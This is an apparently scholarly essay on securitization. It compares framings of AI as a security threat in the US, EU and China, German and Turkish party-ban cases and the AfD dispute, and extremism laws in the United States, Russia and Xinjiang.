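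Critics who drew on Sears replied that Aschenbrenner's essay could help cause the race it predicted. He used the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times, and he worried most that China or another adversary might steal the technology at the last moment. He hoped that a healthy lead would give the United States time for safety work, but the critics doubted that officials who believed survival depended on being ahead would ever feel able to slow down. They noted that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. They also feared that a rival might attack before American AI could overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent.

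Some readers of this exchange objected that AI is too unusual for historical patterns to settle the matter, and others asked what the alternative was if the great powers would accept neither a pause nor a shared project. Aschenbrenner's case also depends on the technical claim that researchers with a lead of a year or two could learn to control such systems within months. If that is true, and if China would race whatever Americans wrote, an appeal to common humanity might only use up the lead. The critics answered that neither government could be sure of winning, so both might prefer to stop. They thought a deal would be easier than in 1946 because neither side yet had the systems it would be giving up. An analysis of rhetoric cannot establish whether China would race regardless or whether control is that easy.

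The two framings differ in who could get a share of the future. Aschenbrenner wrote of protecting "the free world", and he appears to have believed that an American victory would be good for people elsewhere, so his view is an inclusive universalism. In practice, the winner would decide what share the Chinese government's values got. If AI itself is the danger, the two governments can be on the same side. But humanity would then have an enemy on this planet after all, and people who welcomed that enemy, or wanted to give AIs a share, might look like traitors to their species. Some participants in the AI debate already make similar accusations against each other.

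### Threats, risks and the word "safety"

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how American institutions present AI as a security issue. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. In threat-based language, they write, someone or something is about to do direct harm, and survival justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. In risk-based language, existing conditions could lead to harm, and the response is to take precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins.

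The government texts differed by institution. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67 per cent of the codings and regulation 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, militarization made up 1.60 per cent and regulation 20.32 per cent. Most of the technical texts took humanity as the referent object, but some were risk-based and others threat-based. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientific meetings, as risk-based because they call for research and international governance. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat-based. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They class Aschenbrenner's essay as threat-based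 and national.

The classification of the one-sentence statement is doubtful because the statement contains no named opponent and no call to break a rule. The percentages are also weak evidence about the effects of language, because a commission on national security would write about armed forces in any case. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the impact of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how speakers frame the threat and which measures follow. They support this with examples rather than a measurement. In one example, Washington might make companies guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also keep the models from terrorists.

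*Progressive and regressive securitisation* instead focuses moral assessment on the referent object and warns against thinking of war only in terms of nations and states. On exclusion, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells seem closer to the truth. Sears and the crusaders Schmitt had in mind all claimed to protect humanity, but Sears asked rivals to restrain themselves together, while the crusaders wanted to defeat an enemy.

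Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts issued by the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which terms appeared within the same 15-word span more often than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means a chance association and 1 means that two terms always occur together. They also identified the terms with the strongest links to other well-connected terms, and treated these as signs of how each government enforces its rules.

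| | Central terms for enforcement | Terms closest to "safety" | What AI is treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | conformity assessment, notified body | health (0.517), security (0.319) | a product to certify |
| United States | education, employment, finance | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | a system to improve |
| China | generated content, labelling | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) | infrastructure to keep stable |

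Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things, so they can agree on "AI safety" without agreeing on what to govern. The American result is weak, however, because "robustness" and "reliability" each occur in only 15 windows, the number that a single use of a word would produce. The European link with health is much stronger, at 975 windows, and the Chinese link with stability falls in between, at 135. Policy texts may also differ from what officials do.

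If the conclusion is even roughly right, a promise to protect humanity from unsafe AI could hide a disagreement about who is dangerous. A peaceful dissident movement could count as unsafe if safety means social stability, whereas hardly any value system would if safety means that products do not injure people.

### A common danger or a common enemy

Sears's shorter cases include one of the more successful attempts to treat something as a threat to humanity, the response to the hole in the ozone layer. Scientists blamed certain chemicals, and governments agreed to phase them out. Manufacturers had to change what they made, but nobody had to treat them as outlaws. An agreement on AI could work the same way if it banned a dangerous use for everyone, including the governments that proposed it. A speech that names a people or a creed as the danger is much closer to what Schmitt described, because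 members of the named group cannot comply without ceasing to be who they are.

Some cases fall in between. If a sect were developing a plague to kill everyone, a government could truthfully say that its members threatened humanity. It could still direct its measures at the laboratory and the people who worked there, and let a court hear their defence. The sect's other followers might have known nothing about the plague.

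The question of who decides remains even when the danger is a technology. Sears hoped for agreement among the great powers, since nobody else could act on humanity's behalf. Hobson and Corry feared rule by a global security elite. An agreement between the United States and China could fulfil that hope and also realise that fear. It might prevent a war and a reckless race, which would greatly benefit people everywhere. It might also let two governments decide, in the name of eight billion people, which values were safe enough to receive a share. A state outside the agreement would have good reason to ask for a vote on how the danger is defined, and for inspections of the great powers' data centres as well as its own.

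## When have democracies banned parties for their values?

The chair of the Concord asked the delegates to exclude the Fallow movement in a single night, on the chair's word. Some democracies also exclude groups for their aims, but they set the procedure in advance and leave the decision to a court. Their record shows how far a community can examine a claim that a group's values are dangerous without suspending its own rules.

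### Militant democracy

A militant democracy legally restricts parties or groups that aim to abolish it. The term comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power. In two 1937 articles titled *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*, he described fascism more as a technique for gaining power than as a set of ideas. Fascist parties used free speech, elections and parliamentary seats to gain enough power to abolish all three, and democratic governments allowed this because they felt bound to treat every party alike. Loewenstein surveyed the laws that European states had passed in response, including bans on private militias, political uniforms and subversive parties. He wanted more such laws, and thought democracies should defend themselves "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

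That sentence has the form of a securitizing move, and the threat was real. Hitler's government outlawed all other parties within six months of taking office. But the German example is weaker evidence for party bans than it looks. The authorities had banned the Nazi Party after its failed putsch of 1923, and it was legal again by 1925. Hitler later used the Weimar constitution's emergency powers, which were meant to protect the republic, to suspend civil liberties.

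West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, contains a narrower power to ban parties. Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the country's existence. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that only the federal government or either chamber, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, can apply for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. The court has done so twice in 75 years.

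A ban under Article 21 is an awkward case for securitization theory because it follows a rule instead of breaking one. The Basic Law specified beforehand when a party's freedom would end and who would have to prove it.

### Four German decisions

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party in 1949, and it won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. Before banning the party in 1952, the court had to define the free democratic basic order. The judges described a system under the rule of law that rests on majority will, freedom and equality, and that rules out arbitrary power. They listed human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts and the right to form an opposition among its minimum features. They found that the party resembled Hitler's in its programme, leading members and top-down organization. The party's members of parliament lost their seats.

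The case against the Communist Party took almost five years and ended in a ban in 1956. The judges held that a party that rejects the constitution's highest principles is unconstitutional only if it also takes an actively belligerent, aggressive attitude towards the existing order and has a fixed intention of fighting it. The test did not require any prospect of success, so the Communists' weakness was no defence. They had won only 2.2 per cent of the vote in the 1953 federal election.

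In 2001 the German government and both chambers of parliament asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. The court ended the case in 2003, chiefly because the intelligence services had informants high up in the party (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). If state agents help to write a party's statements, the state can't fairly use those statements as evidence against the party. When the Bundesrat applied again in 2013, it had to show that the services had deactivated their informants in the party's leadership.

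The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describes a party ban as a democracy's "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". The judges reduced the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. They asked whether the NPD aimed to abolish any of these, whether it worked systematically towards that aim, and whether there were specific and weighty signs that it might succeed. The court called this last requirement "potentiality", which demands less than proof of a concrete danger but more than hostile intentions.

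The NPD was working systematically towards an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, with most rights denied to everyone else. The court declined to ban it only because it was too weak to succeed. According to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the party had fewer than 6,000 members and no prospect of a majority, and other parties refused to form coalitions with it. The judges accepted that its supporters sometimes frightened people, but left that to the police and the criminal courts. They also expressly abandoned the 1956 rule that a party's chances of success were irrelevant. The Communist Party might have survived the new test on its election results alone, but unlike the NPD, it had the East German government as an ally.

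Parliament responded in 2017 by amending Article 21 to let the state stop funding a party it could not ban. In January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat, from state funding for six years. The judges again required hostile aims and systematic action, but not potentiality (a possibility of success), because the party remained free to campaign, though losing the money may still keep a weak party from growing.

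### A party in government

Turkey's Islamist Welfare Party (Refah Partisi) came first in the 1995 election with about a fifth of the vote, and its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister of a coalition in 1996. A prosecutor applied for the party's dissolution in May 1997, and Erbakan resigned the following month under pressure from the army. In January 1998, Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the party was a centre of activities against secularism and dissolved it.

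In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the party's dissolution. It held that a party may campaign to change even the basic structure of the state if its methods are legal and democratic and the change is compatible with democratic principles. It also held that a ban must meet a pressing social need. To assess that need, the judges considered whether the danger was imminent enough, whether the leaders' words and acts could be attributed to the party, and whether together these clearly showed that the party advocated an undemocratic society.

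The judges answered yes each time. Refah's leaders had proposed separate legal systems for different religious communities, some had called for Islamic law, and the party had not clearly distanced itself from members who spoke of using force. Its popularity counted against it because it might soon have governed without a coalition partner to restrain it, and the judges didn't think a state had to wait for that to happen. They considered the ban proportionate partly because only five of the party's members of parliament lost their seats, while 152 kept theirs.

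Refah's defenders could point out that none of this was in its programme, that some of the speeches were several years old, and that the party introduced no such laws during its year in office. The army's role is also troubling, since a court that rules after generals have forced out the government may not judge the danger freely.

After the ban, some of Refah's younger politicians, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a party that disclaimed any wish for an Islamic state and won the 2002 election. In 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of dissolving that party too. The ban may have led Islamists to moderate their aims, or only to conceal them. Erdoğan's later concentration of power has persuaded many people that they concealed them, though it owed little to the plans for religious law that the judges had relied on in Refah's case.

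### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD) is now the largest opposition party in Germany, and by early December 2026 nobody had applied to ban it. The legal dispute so far concerns an earlier step, which is how the domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, classifies the party. *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), an order of the Cologne administrative court (VG Köln), gives the history. In 2019 the service announced that it was examining the party, and the court forbade it to say so publicly. In 2021 the service prepared to treat the AfD as a suspected extremist case, and the party's lawsuits against this failed. On 2 May 2025 the service raised the classification to "confirmed right-wing extremist".

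The service based the upgrade mainly on the AfD's idea of the German people as a community of descent, which the service believes denies equal standing to citizens with family roots in Muslim countries. It also told the court that the AfD regards Germans from immigrant families as an existential threat to the German people. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the service was accusing the party of making securitizing moves in the name of societal security. The AfD made a similar accusation in return. It argued that the then interior minister had ordered the upgrade for political reasons and that the service had ignored comparable remarks by Christian Democrats. It also argued that by "remigration" it meant only lawful returns of foreigners.

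On 26 February 2026 the Cologne court suspended the upgrade until it could hear the case in full. Junge Welt's *AfD gewinnt in Eilverfahren um Einstufung als »rechtsextrem«* (2026) reports that the judges were sufficiently certain of anti-constitutional efforts within the party. But Shelton and Hallam's *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (2026) explains that the judges could not establish, on a summary examination, that such positions dominated the party as a whole. The AfD therefore remained a suspected case. In October a higher court in Lüneburg, also in summary proceedings, ruled the other way on the party's Lower Saxony branch. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the court found adequate evidence of a racist idea of the people, systematic hostility to Muslims, and attacks on democracy and the rule of law. The decisions are compatible because a branch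 can be more extreme than its party.

Authorities can restrict some rights of a legal party and its members without a hearing before the Constitutional Court. A court in Saxony-Anhalt confirmed in August that the authorities may revoke the gun licences of AfD members and supporters, as n-tv's *Urteil* (2026) reports. Brandenburg's government banned the party's promotional material from schools, citing the classification of its state branch.

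The AfD then won the September election in Saxony-Anhalt without a majority. Its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, was due to stand for state premier on 8 December and could become the first AfD politician to lead a state government. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* covers the debate around the election about banning the party. Defence minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed seeking a ban on the party's branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. Chancellor Friedrich Merz did not rule out acting against part of the party, but said the hurdles were very high. Markus Söder, who leads the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, feared that a ban would create martyrs. In a poll of 1,000 people in May, 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

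Lawyers also disagree about banning the AfD. At least 1,051 of them signed an open letter demanding immediate proceedings (n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks an application for a ban would be unwise and have no chance of success (n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026). On 1 December, Social Democratic interior ministers from three states renewed the demand that the authorities examine a ban (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Vor Innenministerkonferenz*, 2026).

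The potentiality requirement would hardly protect the AfD, which can clearly win power. The outcome of a trial would depend on what the party wants, whether it is acting systematically to achieve it, and whether its most extreme members represent the rest. The Cologne order suggests that applicants for a ban could have difficulty proving that last point. But it is a provisional ruling by a lower court on an intelligence classification, and the Constitutional Court would hear its own evidence.

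### Tolerating the intolerant

The AfD's strength also exposes a difficulty in the 2017 test. A democracy has no need to ban a weak party, but banning one that is strong enough to be dangerous deprives millions of voters of the party they chose, and the government applying for the ban may be trying to remove its main competitor. Philosophers who defend some exclusion have tried to say when the danger is great enough to justify it.

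In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that unlimited tolerance leads to the disappearance of tolerance, because the intolerant will destroy the tolerant. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant views while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though readers often cite his argument as a general licence to suppress them. He claimed a right to use force in case the followers of such views refused to argue and answered with "fists or pistols". His test therefore depends more on how people pursue their values than on the values themselves.

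In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others refuse to tolerate it, since it rejects the principle it would be appealing to. But he thought others may restrict its freedom only when they sincerely and with good reason believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. He expected many intolerant people who lived under free institutions to become attached to them, unless their sect started out so strong or grew so fast that there was no time for this. On his view, the NPD should stay legal, as the court decided. Whether the AfD should stay legal depends on its aims and on the strength of German institutions.

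Alexander Kirshner, in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), gives more weight to what the excluded lose. He holds that opponents of democracy keep a legitimate claim to take part in it, so that even a justified exclusion wrongs someone or at least carries a real moral cost. A democracy should intervene only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate. It should do no more than that requires, and it should take responsibility for the harm and work towards a system in which everyone can participate again. Regret thus has practical consequences, because a government that regrets an exclusion has to look for ways to end it. (Rita Floyd, a securitization theorist, makes related demands of emergency measures in general.)

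Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman reject the whole approach in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017). They argue that somebody must decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, and that this decision cannot be fully democratic because it determines who may take part in democratic decisions. A legal definition cannot settle the question either, because someone has to interpret it. They conclude that the choice is ultimately arbitrary, much as Carl Schmitt thought the choice of an enemy was, and that the power to make it could damage democracy in the way its defenders fear.

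German law partly supports the objection that party bans are arbitrary. In 1956 the constitutional judges treated a party's chance of success as irrelevant, but by 2017 they had made it a condition of a ban, although the relevant words of Article 21 did not require the change. A party's survival could therefore depend on which generation of judges heard its case. But in 2017 the judges agreed with the Bundesrat about the NPD's aims and still refused the ban, for reasons that anyone could check against membership figures and election results, so discretion in hard cases does not make every case arbitrary. The objection is strongest where a test has no factual component, as when officials may treat a belief or an ethnic identity as extremism in itself.

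Rejecting all bans is also risky, because criminal law can deal with a party that organizes violence but gives little protection against one that wins power peacefully and then abolishes elections.

### Threats proved and threats declared

The German system has one form of exclusion that a court decides and another that officials can begin on their own. The table compares both with a speech like the one in the Concord.

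| | Ban by the Constitutional Court | Intelligence classification | Threat speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Hostile aims, systematic action, possible success | Factual signs of efforts against the constitution | Whatever persuades the audience |
| Judge | A court that did not bring the case | The service, then a court if the party sues | The audience |
| Right of reply | Before the decision | Usually after it | Only if the audience insists |
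| Proportionality | No separate test, but a lesser measure exists | Graded levels of observation | Depends on what the speaker demands |
| Reversal | No expiry date | A court can suspend it | When the audience changes its mind |

A court considers separately whether a party is hateful and whether it is dangerous, two questions that are run together in a frightening speech. This distinction mattered in the NPD case because the judges could agree that the party was hateful and still find that it posed too little danger to justify a ban. The Concord's delegates could make the same distinction, but they would not be required to.

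Parties can challenge a classification in court, but their right of reply is weaker than this suggests. The Cologne judges held that Germany's domestic intelligence service did not have to hear the AfD before raising its classification, and the party complained that it received the service's report only after suing. By then the label was public, and nearly ten months passed before the court suspended it.

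Party bans are weak on proportionality and hard to reverse. The German judges apply no separate proportionality test, whereas the Refah judges weighed the severity of the measure under European human rights law. The German judges nevertheless consider their conditions compatible with that law. A German ban also forbids substitute organizations, but when Communists founded a new party in 1968, the government let it operate although the 1956 ban remained in force. Loss of funding is easier to undo than a ban because it lapses after six years unless the court renews it.

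### Safeguards without a court

A few companies or governments in control of advanced AI could adopt several of these safeguards on their own. They could publish a test that required hostile acts as well as hostile values, and release their evidence for outsiders to check. Potentiality would need rethinking, because six thousand people with powerful AI and a large territory might do damage that the NPD never could. A group's present weakness would therefore be a poorer guide to its future. But a group might be safe to leave with a share despite its aims if its AI systems had limits it could not remove.

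A right of reply needs only someone willing to listen and a defendant who can see the accusations. But its value also depends on a rule from the NPD case, which forbids the state to spy on a party's legal strategy. Those who control AI might run the systems on which an accused movement writes its defence, so they would have to bind themselves not to read it. Instead of excluding a group entirely, they could ban particular uses or give it a smaller share. They could also hold a suspended group's share in reserve for a fixed period, because if they distributed it at once, other people might settle the territory before an appeal succeeded.

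An independent judge is harder to provide. The Cologne court backed its order with fines of up to 10,000 euros per breach, a trivial sum for the German state. The order works because ministers and officials are used to obeying courts, and because a government that openly defied one would face resistance from its own staff, parliament and voters. If the controllers of advanced AI needed none of these people, they could appoint a panel of judges, ignore its rulings against them, and drop their published tests, hearings and reserved shares whenever they wished.

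A panel might have real force if several controllers held power and none could act alone, since each could help enforce a ruling against the others. That would protect a controller accused by its rivals. A movement with no such power would still need at least one controller willing to defend it, even though all of them could gain by dividing its share.

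## How did states come to treat religious and ethnic identity as extremism?

The German judges who declined to ban the NPD asked what the party did and whether it could succeed. After 2001, other governments adopted security measures that applied regardless of either. These governments were often responding to real killings, but the measures also affected people who had never hurt anyone. The United States used nationality as a sign of possible danger, Russia punished claims to religious truth, and China listed everyday customs as signs of extremism.

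### Registration by nationality

On 6 June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks, US Attorney General John Ashcroft announced the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS). His speech, the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Prepared Remarks on the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System* (2002), described enemy "platoons" who blended in with tourists, students and workers. Their mission, he said, was to "defeat America, destroy our values and kill innocent people".

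The September 11 hijackers had entered on visas, and some had broken the terms. But officials have little to search for when an enemy looks like any other visitor. Attorney General Ashcroft promised to assess visitors individually, yet the government also ordered whole categories of people to register. The Migration Policy Institute's *DHS Announces End to Controversial Post-9/11 Immigrant Registration and Tracking Program* identifies them as men aged 16 and over from 25 countries, all with Muslim majorities except North Korea.

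Between September 2002 and September 2003, 83,519 men already in the country reported to immigration offices for interviews. The government began removal proceedings against 13,799 of them, about one in six. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Immigrant Registration Program*, most of these had overstayed a visa. Officers registered another 93,741 people as they arrived. Human Rights Watch (2016) found that the programme had produced no terrorism convictions. (It also wrote that about 14,000 men had been "ordered deported", but that figure counts the proceedings begun, not their outcome.)

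Defenders of NSEERS told the U.S. House of Representatives that it had identified 11 people linked to terrorism. Being linked to terrorism is far short of being convicted of it, and the Migration Policy Institute notes that the government never published how many people it removed on terrorism grounds. The programme may have deterred someone from coming, which a count of convictions would not show. But to find terrorists already in the country, it relied on them to report to a government office and give their names. Ashcroft's speech described a better method, a pilot scheme that compared arriving visitors' fingerprints with those of known suspects and had led to 1,400 arrests of wanted criminals in five months.

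Ashcroft used the language of war, but he said that the necessary powers were already in American law, some of them since the 1950s. In 2008 a federal appeals court agreed that the programme was lawful. It is therefore a doubtful case of extraordinary measures, even though it treated men as suspects because of where they were born. The government stopped using it in 2011. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016), officials cited efficiency rather than fairness, explaining that the programme was obsolete because automated systems now fingerprinted nearly all visitors, whatever their nationality.

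### A law against claiming the true faith

NSEERS put Muslim men under suspicion without calling their religion extreme. Russia's law "On Countering Extremist Activity", adopted in July 2002, went further. In *Examining Counter-Extremism and Religion during the Late Putin Era*, Verkhovsky (2025) thinks it is an exaggeration to attribute the law to the September 2001 attacks. Russians more often associated it with the far right, and attempts to pass a similar law had begun years earlier.

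In 2002 the Russian Federation defined extremism to include stirring up racial, national or religious strife, "and also social hatred associated with violence". Only social hatred had to be associated with violence, so the law already covered nonviolent religious strife. An amendment in 2007 removed the reference to violence. Critics nonetheless often date the decisive change to 2007, and Lantos Swett (2014), of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, wrote that the amendment extended the law to nonviolent people.

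The law also covered propaganda for the superiority of people on the basis of their religion. Verkhovsky traces the phrase to Russia's constitution, where it was presumably meant to forbid calls for discrimination. But most believers think their own religion is truer than others. *Anti-Extremist Legislation and Its Enforcement* (2007), by the SOVA Center, the Moscow research group that Verkhovsky directs, warned that the clause could punish this common and harmless belief. The group still thought that the 2007 amendments had, overall, improved on the 2006 definition, under which a drunk man who threatened a policeman counted as an extremist.

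Prosecutors used the superiority clause against the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom officials had failed to ban in the 1990s over their isolation from society and their refusal of blood transfusions. From 2009, courts banned the group's literature for asserting religious superiority, and then banned local congregations for using the literature. On 20 April 2017 the Supreme Court banned the national organization and all its remaining branches, because the "violations" had continued. After that, holding a prayer meeting could count as the crime of continuing an extremist organization's work. In August a court banned the Witnesses' translation of the Bible.

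The evidence in such cases came largely from academic experts. Verkhovsky describes some experts who listed differences between a group's doctrine and Orthodox Christianity and concluded, without further argument, that the text was extremist. SOVA counted 4 new defendants among Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017, 36 in 2018 and 213 in 2019. In 2023 courts convicted 153 Witnesses and sent 48 of them to prison.

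The Witnesses refuse on principle to take part in politics and are generally pacifists. They were also the main victims of the violence the law was supposed to prevent. In 2015 and 2016, SOVA recorded more than twenty serious attacks a year motivated by religious hatred, most of them against Witnesses.

Verkhovsky's explanation begins with a conflict in the North Caucasus, where preachers of Salafism, a strict form of Islam new to the area, clashed with the local Muslim establishment, and heavy state intervention helped turn the dispute into an armed one. Officials concluded that unfamiliar religion causes violence, and they applied that conclusion to every religion they found unfamiliar. By 2021 Russia's national security strategy treated the erosion of "traditional values" as a danger to the existence of the country's "state-forming people". This is a claim about societal security, and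 it can be used against almost any minority. SOVA Center (2025) covers prosecutions over LGBT "extremism" under the heading of associations contrary to traditional values. *Anti-Extremism Lawmaking in 2025* (SOVA Center, 2026) reports that legislators widened the definition of an extremist organization again in July 2025.

The Venice Commission's *Russia*, a 2012 opinion by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, accepted that fighting extremism was a legitimate aim. But it objected that the definitions of extremism were too vague for people to know how to comply, and that the acts they covered "do not all contain an element of violence".

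### Xinjiang and the "three evils"

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. In June 2001, before the September 11 attacks, China signed a convention with Russia and four Central Asian states against terrorism, separatism and extremism, which Chinese officials call the "three evils". The convention still defined extremism as the use of violence to seize or keep power or to change a state's constitution.

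In January 2002 the Chinese government published a report blaming "East Turkestan" forces for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths since 1990. Supporters of independence for Xinjiang call the region East Turkestan. That summer the United States listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, or ETIM, a small militant group based in Afghanistan, as a terrorist organization, and the United Nations followed in September. An American statement attributed all the violence in the Chinese report to ETIM, although the report itself had not. In 2020 the United States took the group off one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. Uyghur militants who called themselves the Turkistan Islamic Party were fighting in Syria during much of that time.

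The worst violence began in 2009, when riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them members of China's Han majority. In October 2013 a car ploughed through a crowd at Tiananmen Square in Beijing and killed two bystanders. Attackers with knives murdered 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014, and in May others drove into an Urumqi street market, threw explosives and killed 39. These were deliberate attacks on civilians, and any government would have hunted the people behind them. Dawn's *China sets rules on beards, veils to combat extremism in Xinjiang* (2017) reports that Beijing blamed the region's unrest on militants and separatists, while rights groups said it was more a reaction to repression. Both could be partly right, since repression may have helped cause the attacks, though it would not excuse them.

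China's leader, Xi Jinping, responded with a "Strike Hard" campaign. In 2014 speeches to officials, which were leaked to the *New York Times* and published in 2019, he demanded "absolutely no mercy" and likened extremism to an infectious disease. He also told officials to respect Uyghurs' right to worship and rejected proposals to eliminate Islam. The comparison with disease may have mattered more than these limits, because it suggests acting against people before they show signs of extremism.

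### Beards, names and television

Xinjiang's legislature adopted its rules on "de-extremification" on 29 March 2017, and they took effect three days later. *New Xinjiang regulation aims to prevent extremism* (Mao and Cui, 2017), a report in the state newspaper *China Daily*, called them the country's first legislation against extremism. State media had described rules of November 2014 in much the same way, according to Radio Free Asia's *Religious Extremism Law Imposes New Restrictions on China's Uyghurs*. DW reports that some towns already had bans on veils and beards, though not all of these were strictly enforced. The 2017 rules extended such bans to the whole region.

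Sun (2021), in *China*, counts fifteen kinds of speech and conduct that the rules classify as primary expressions of extremism. A few involve coercion, such as forcing others to join religious activities or driving people of another ethnicity from their homes. A liberal state might punish those too. The list also includes:

- wearing a face veil
- spreading fanaticism through an "abnormal" beard or a choice of name
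- rejecting state radio and television
- extending the idea of halal beyond food
- marrying by religious rite without the legal formalities
- undermining family planning policy.

The last item on the list covers other extremist speech and acts. Gan noted in the *South China Morning Post* that the rules did not specify what made a beard abnormal. According to DW, staff at stations and airports had to "dissuade" veiled people from entering and report them to the police. Sun points out that many of the listed practices are common among Muslims and that traditional Islamic law requires some of them.

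Some reports overstated the Xinjiang rules. AsiaNews' *Xinjiang, beards, headscarves, religious ceremonies banned* described religious weddings and funerals as forbidden, whereas the rules forbid people to interfere with others' weddings and funerals, or to marry in a religious ceremony without registering the marriage. France and Denmark also ban face veils in public, as a defender of the rules could point out, but a woman who breaks the French ban faces a small fine or a citizenship course. In Xinjiang, the state treated the veil as evidence of a condition it proposed to cure, and the rules provided for "individual and collective" education.

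### Detention and its justification

From spring 2017, the authorities held very large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims without trial in what they called vocational training centres. An October 2018 amendment added the centres to the regional rules. Police also used a data platform that flagged people for investigation.

China has never published a total number of detainees. The early estimates of about a million were based on little evidence. One group of researchers extrapolated from interviews with eight villagers, and the scholar Adrian Zenz from a leaked table covering part of the region. Zenz later raised his figure to as many as 1.8 million, and in 2019 an American defence official said the number was "closer to 3 million" without showing how he reached it. Better evidence came later from satellite images, which showed hundreds of guarded compounds, and from police files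 leaked in 2022, which implied that more than 12 per cent of adults in one southern county had been in a camp or prison. If that rate was typical of the Uyghur south, a million is plausible for the region, while 3 million would require much higher rates elsewhere.

The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. Its staff studied Chinese laws and official documents and interviewed 40 people from the region, 26 of whom had been detained. They found credible allegations of torture and sexual violence, and a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention at least between 2017 and 2019. The office concluded that the treatment of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It also criticized Chinese law for defining "extremism" so vaguely that officials could treat ordinary religious practice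 as a warning sign of violence.

The Chinese government rejected the assessment as disinformation. It describes the centres as schools that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people whom extremists had misled. It compares them with French deradicalization centres and a scheme within Britain's Prevent programme. Its strongest argument is that the large attacks stopped. In a March 2019 paper, the government said that there had been none in Xinjiang for more than two years and that police had arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014.

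Those figures do not show that mass detention was necessary. The lull began at about the time the camps started to fill, after almost three years of arrests, travel restrictions and heavy policing, so the camps cannot be its only cause. If a million people passed through the camps, the government detained 77 people for every one it counted as an arrested terrorist. To justify detaining the other 76, the government would have to show that they were likely to become violent, and a beard or a refusal to watch television is very poor evidence of that.

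In December 2019 Xinjiang's government announced that all the trainees had "graduated". Many sites have since closed, but others have become prisons. The region's prosecutors reported more than 540,000 prosecutions between 2017 and 2021, including those for ordinary crimes. Nobody outside the Chinese state knows how many people are still in prison for conduct on the 2017 list. In September 2025, when Xi visited Urumqi for the region's seventieth anniversary, the government issued another paper defending its policies. In March 2026 the national legislature passed a law promoting Mandarin and a shared Chinese identity among all ethnic groups.

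### Whom the claims had to persuade

The table sets out the roles in each case. None of the speakers needed the consent of the people they described as dangerous.

| | Securitizing actor | Referent object | Main audience | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSEERS, 2002 | Attorney General | American lives and values | Congress, courts, the public | Registration by nationality |
| ETIM listing, 2002 | Chinese government | Territorial unity, public safety | United States, United Nations | International sanctions |
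| Jehovah's Witnesses, 2017 | Justice Ministry, prosecutors | Public safety, traditional values | Supreme Court | Ban, then prosecution for worship |
| Xinjiang, from 2014 | Communist Party leadership | Stability, national unity | Party officials | Rules on custom, mass detention |

The ETIM listing was the narrowest of these measures because it applied to an armed group, not to Uyghurs in general. It may still have made the later steps easier, because the Chinese government could now cite an internationally recognized enemy whenever foreigners asked about Xinjiang.

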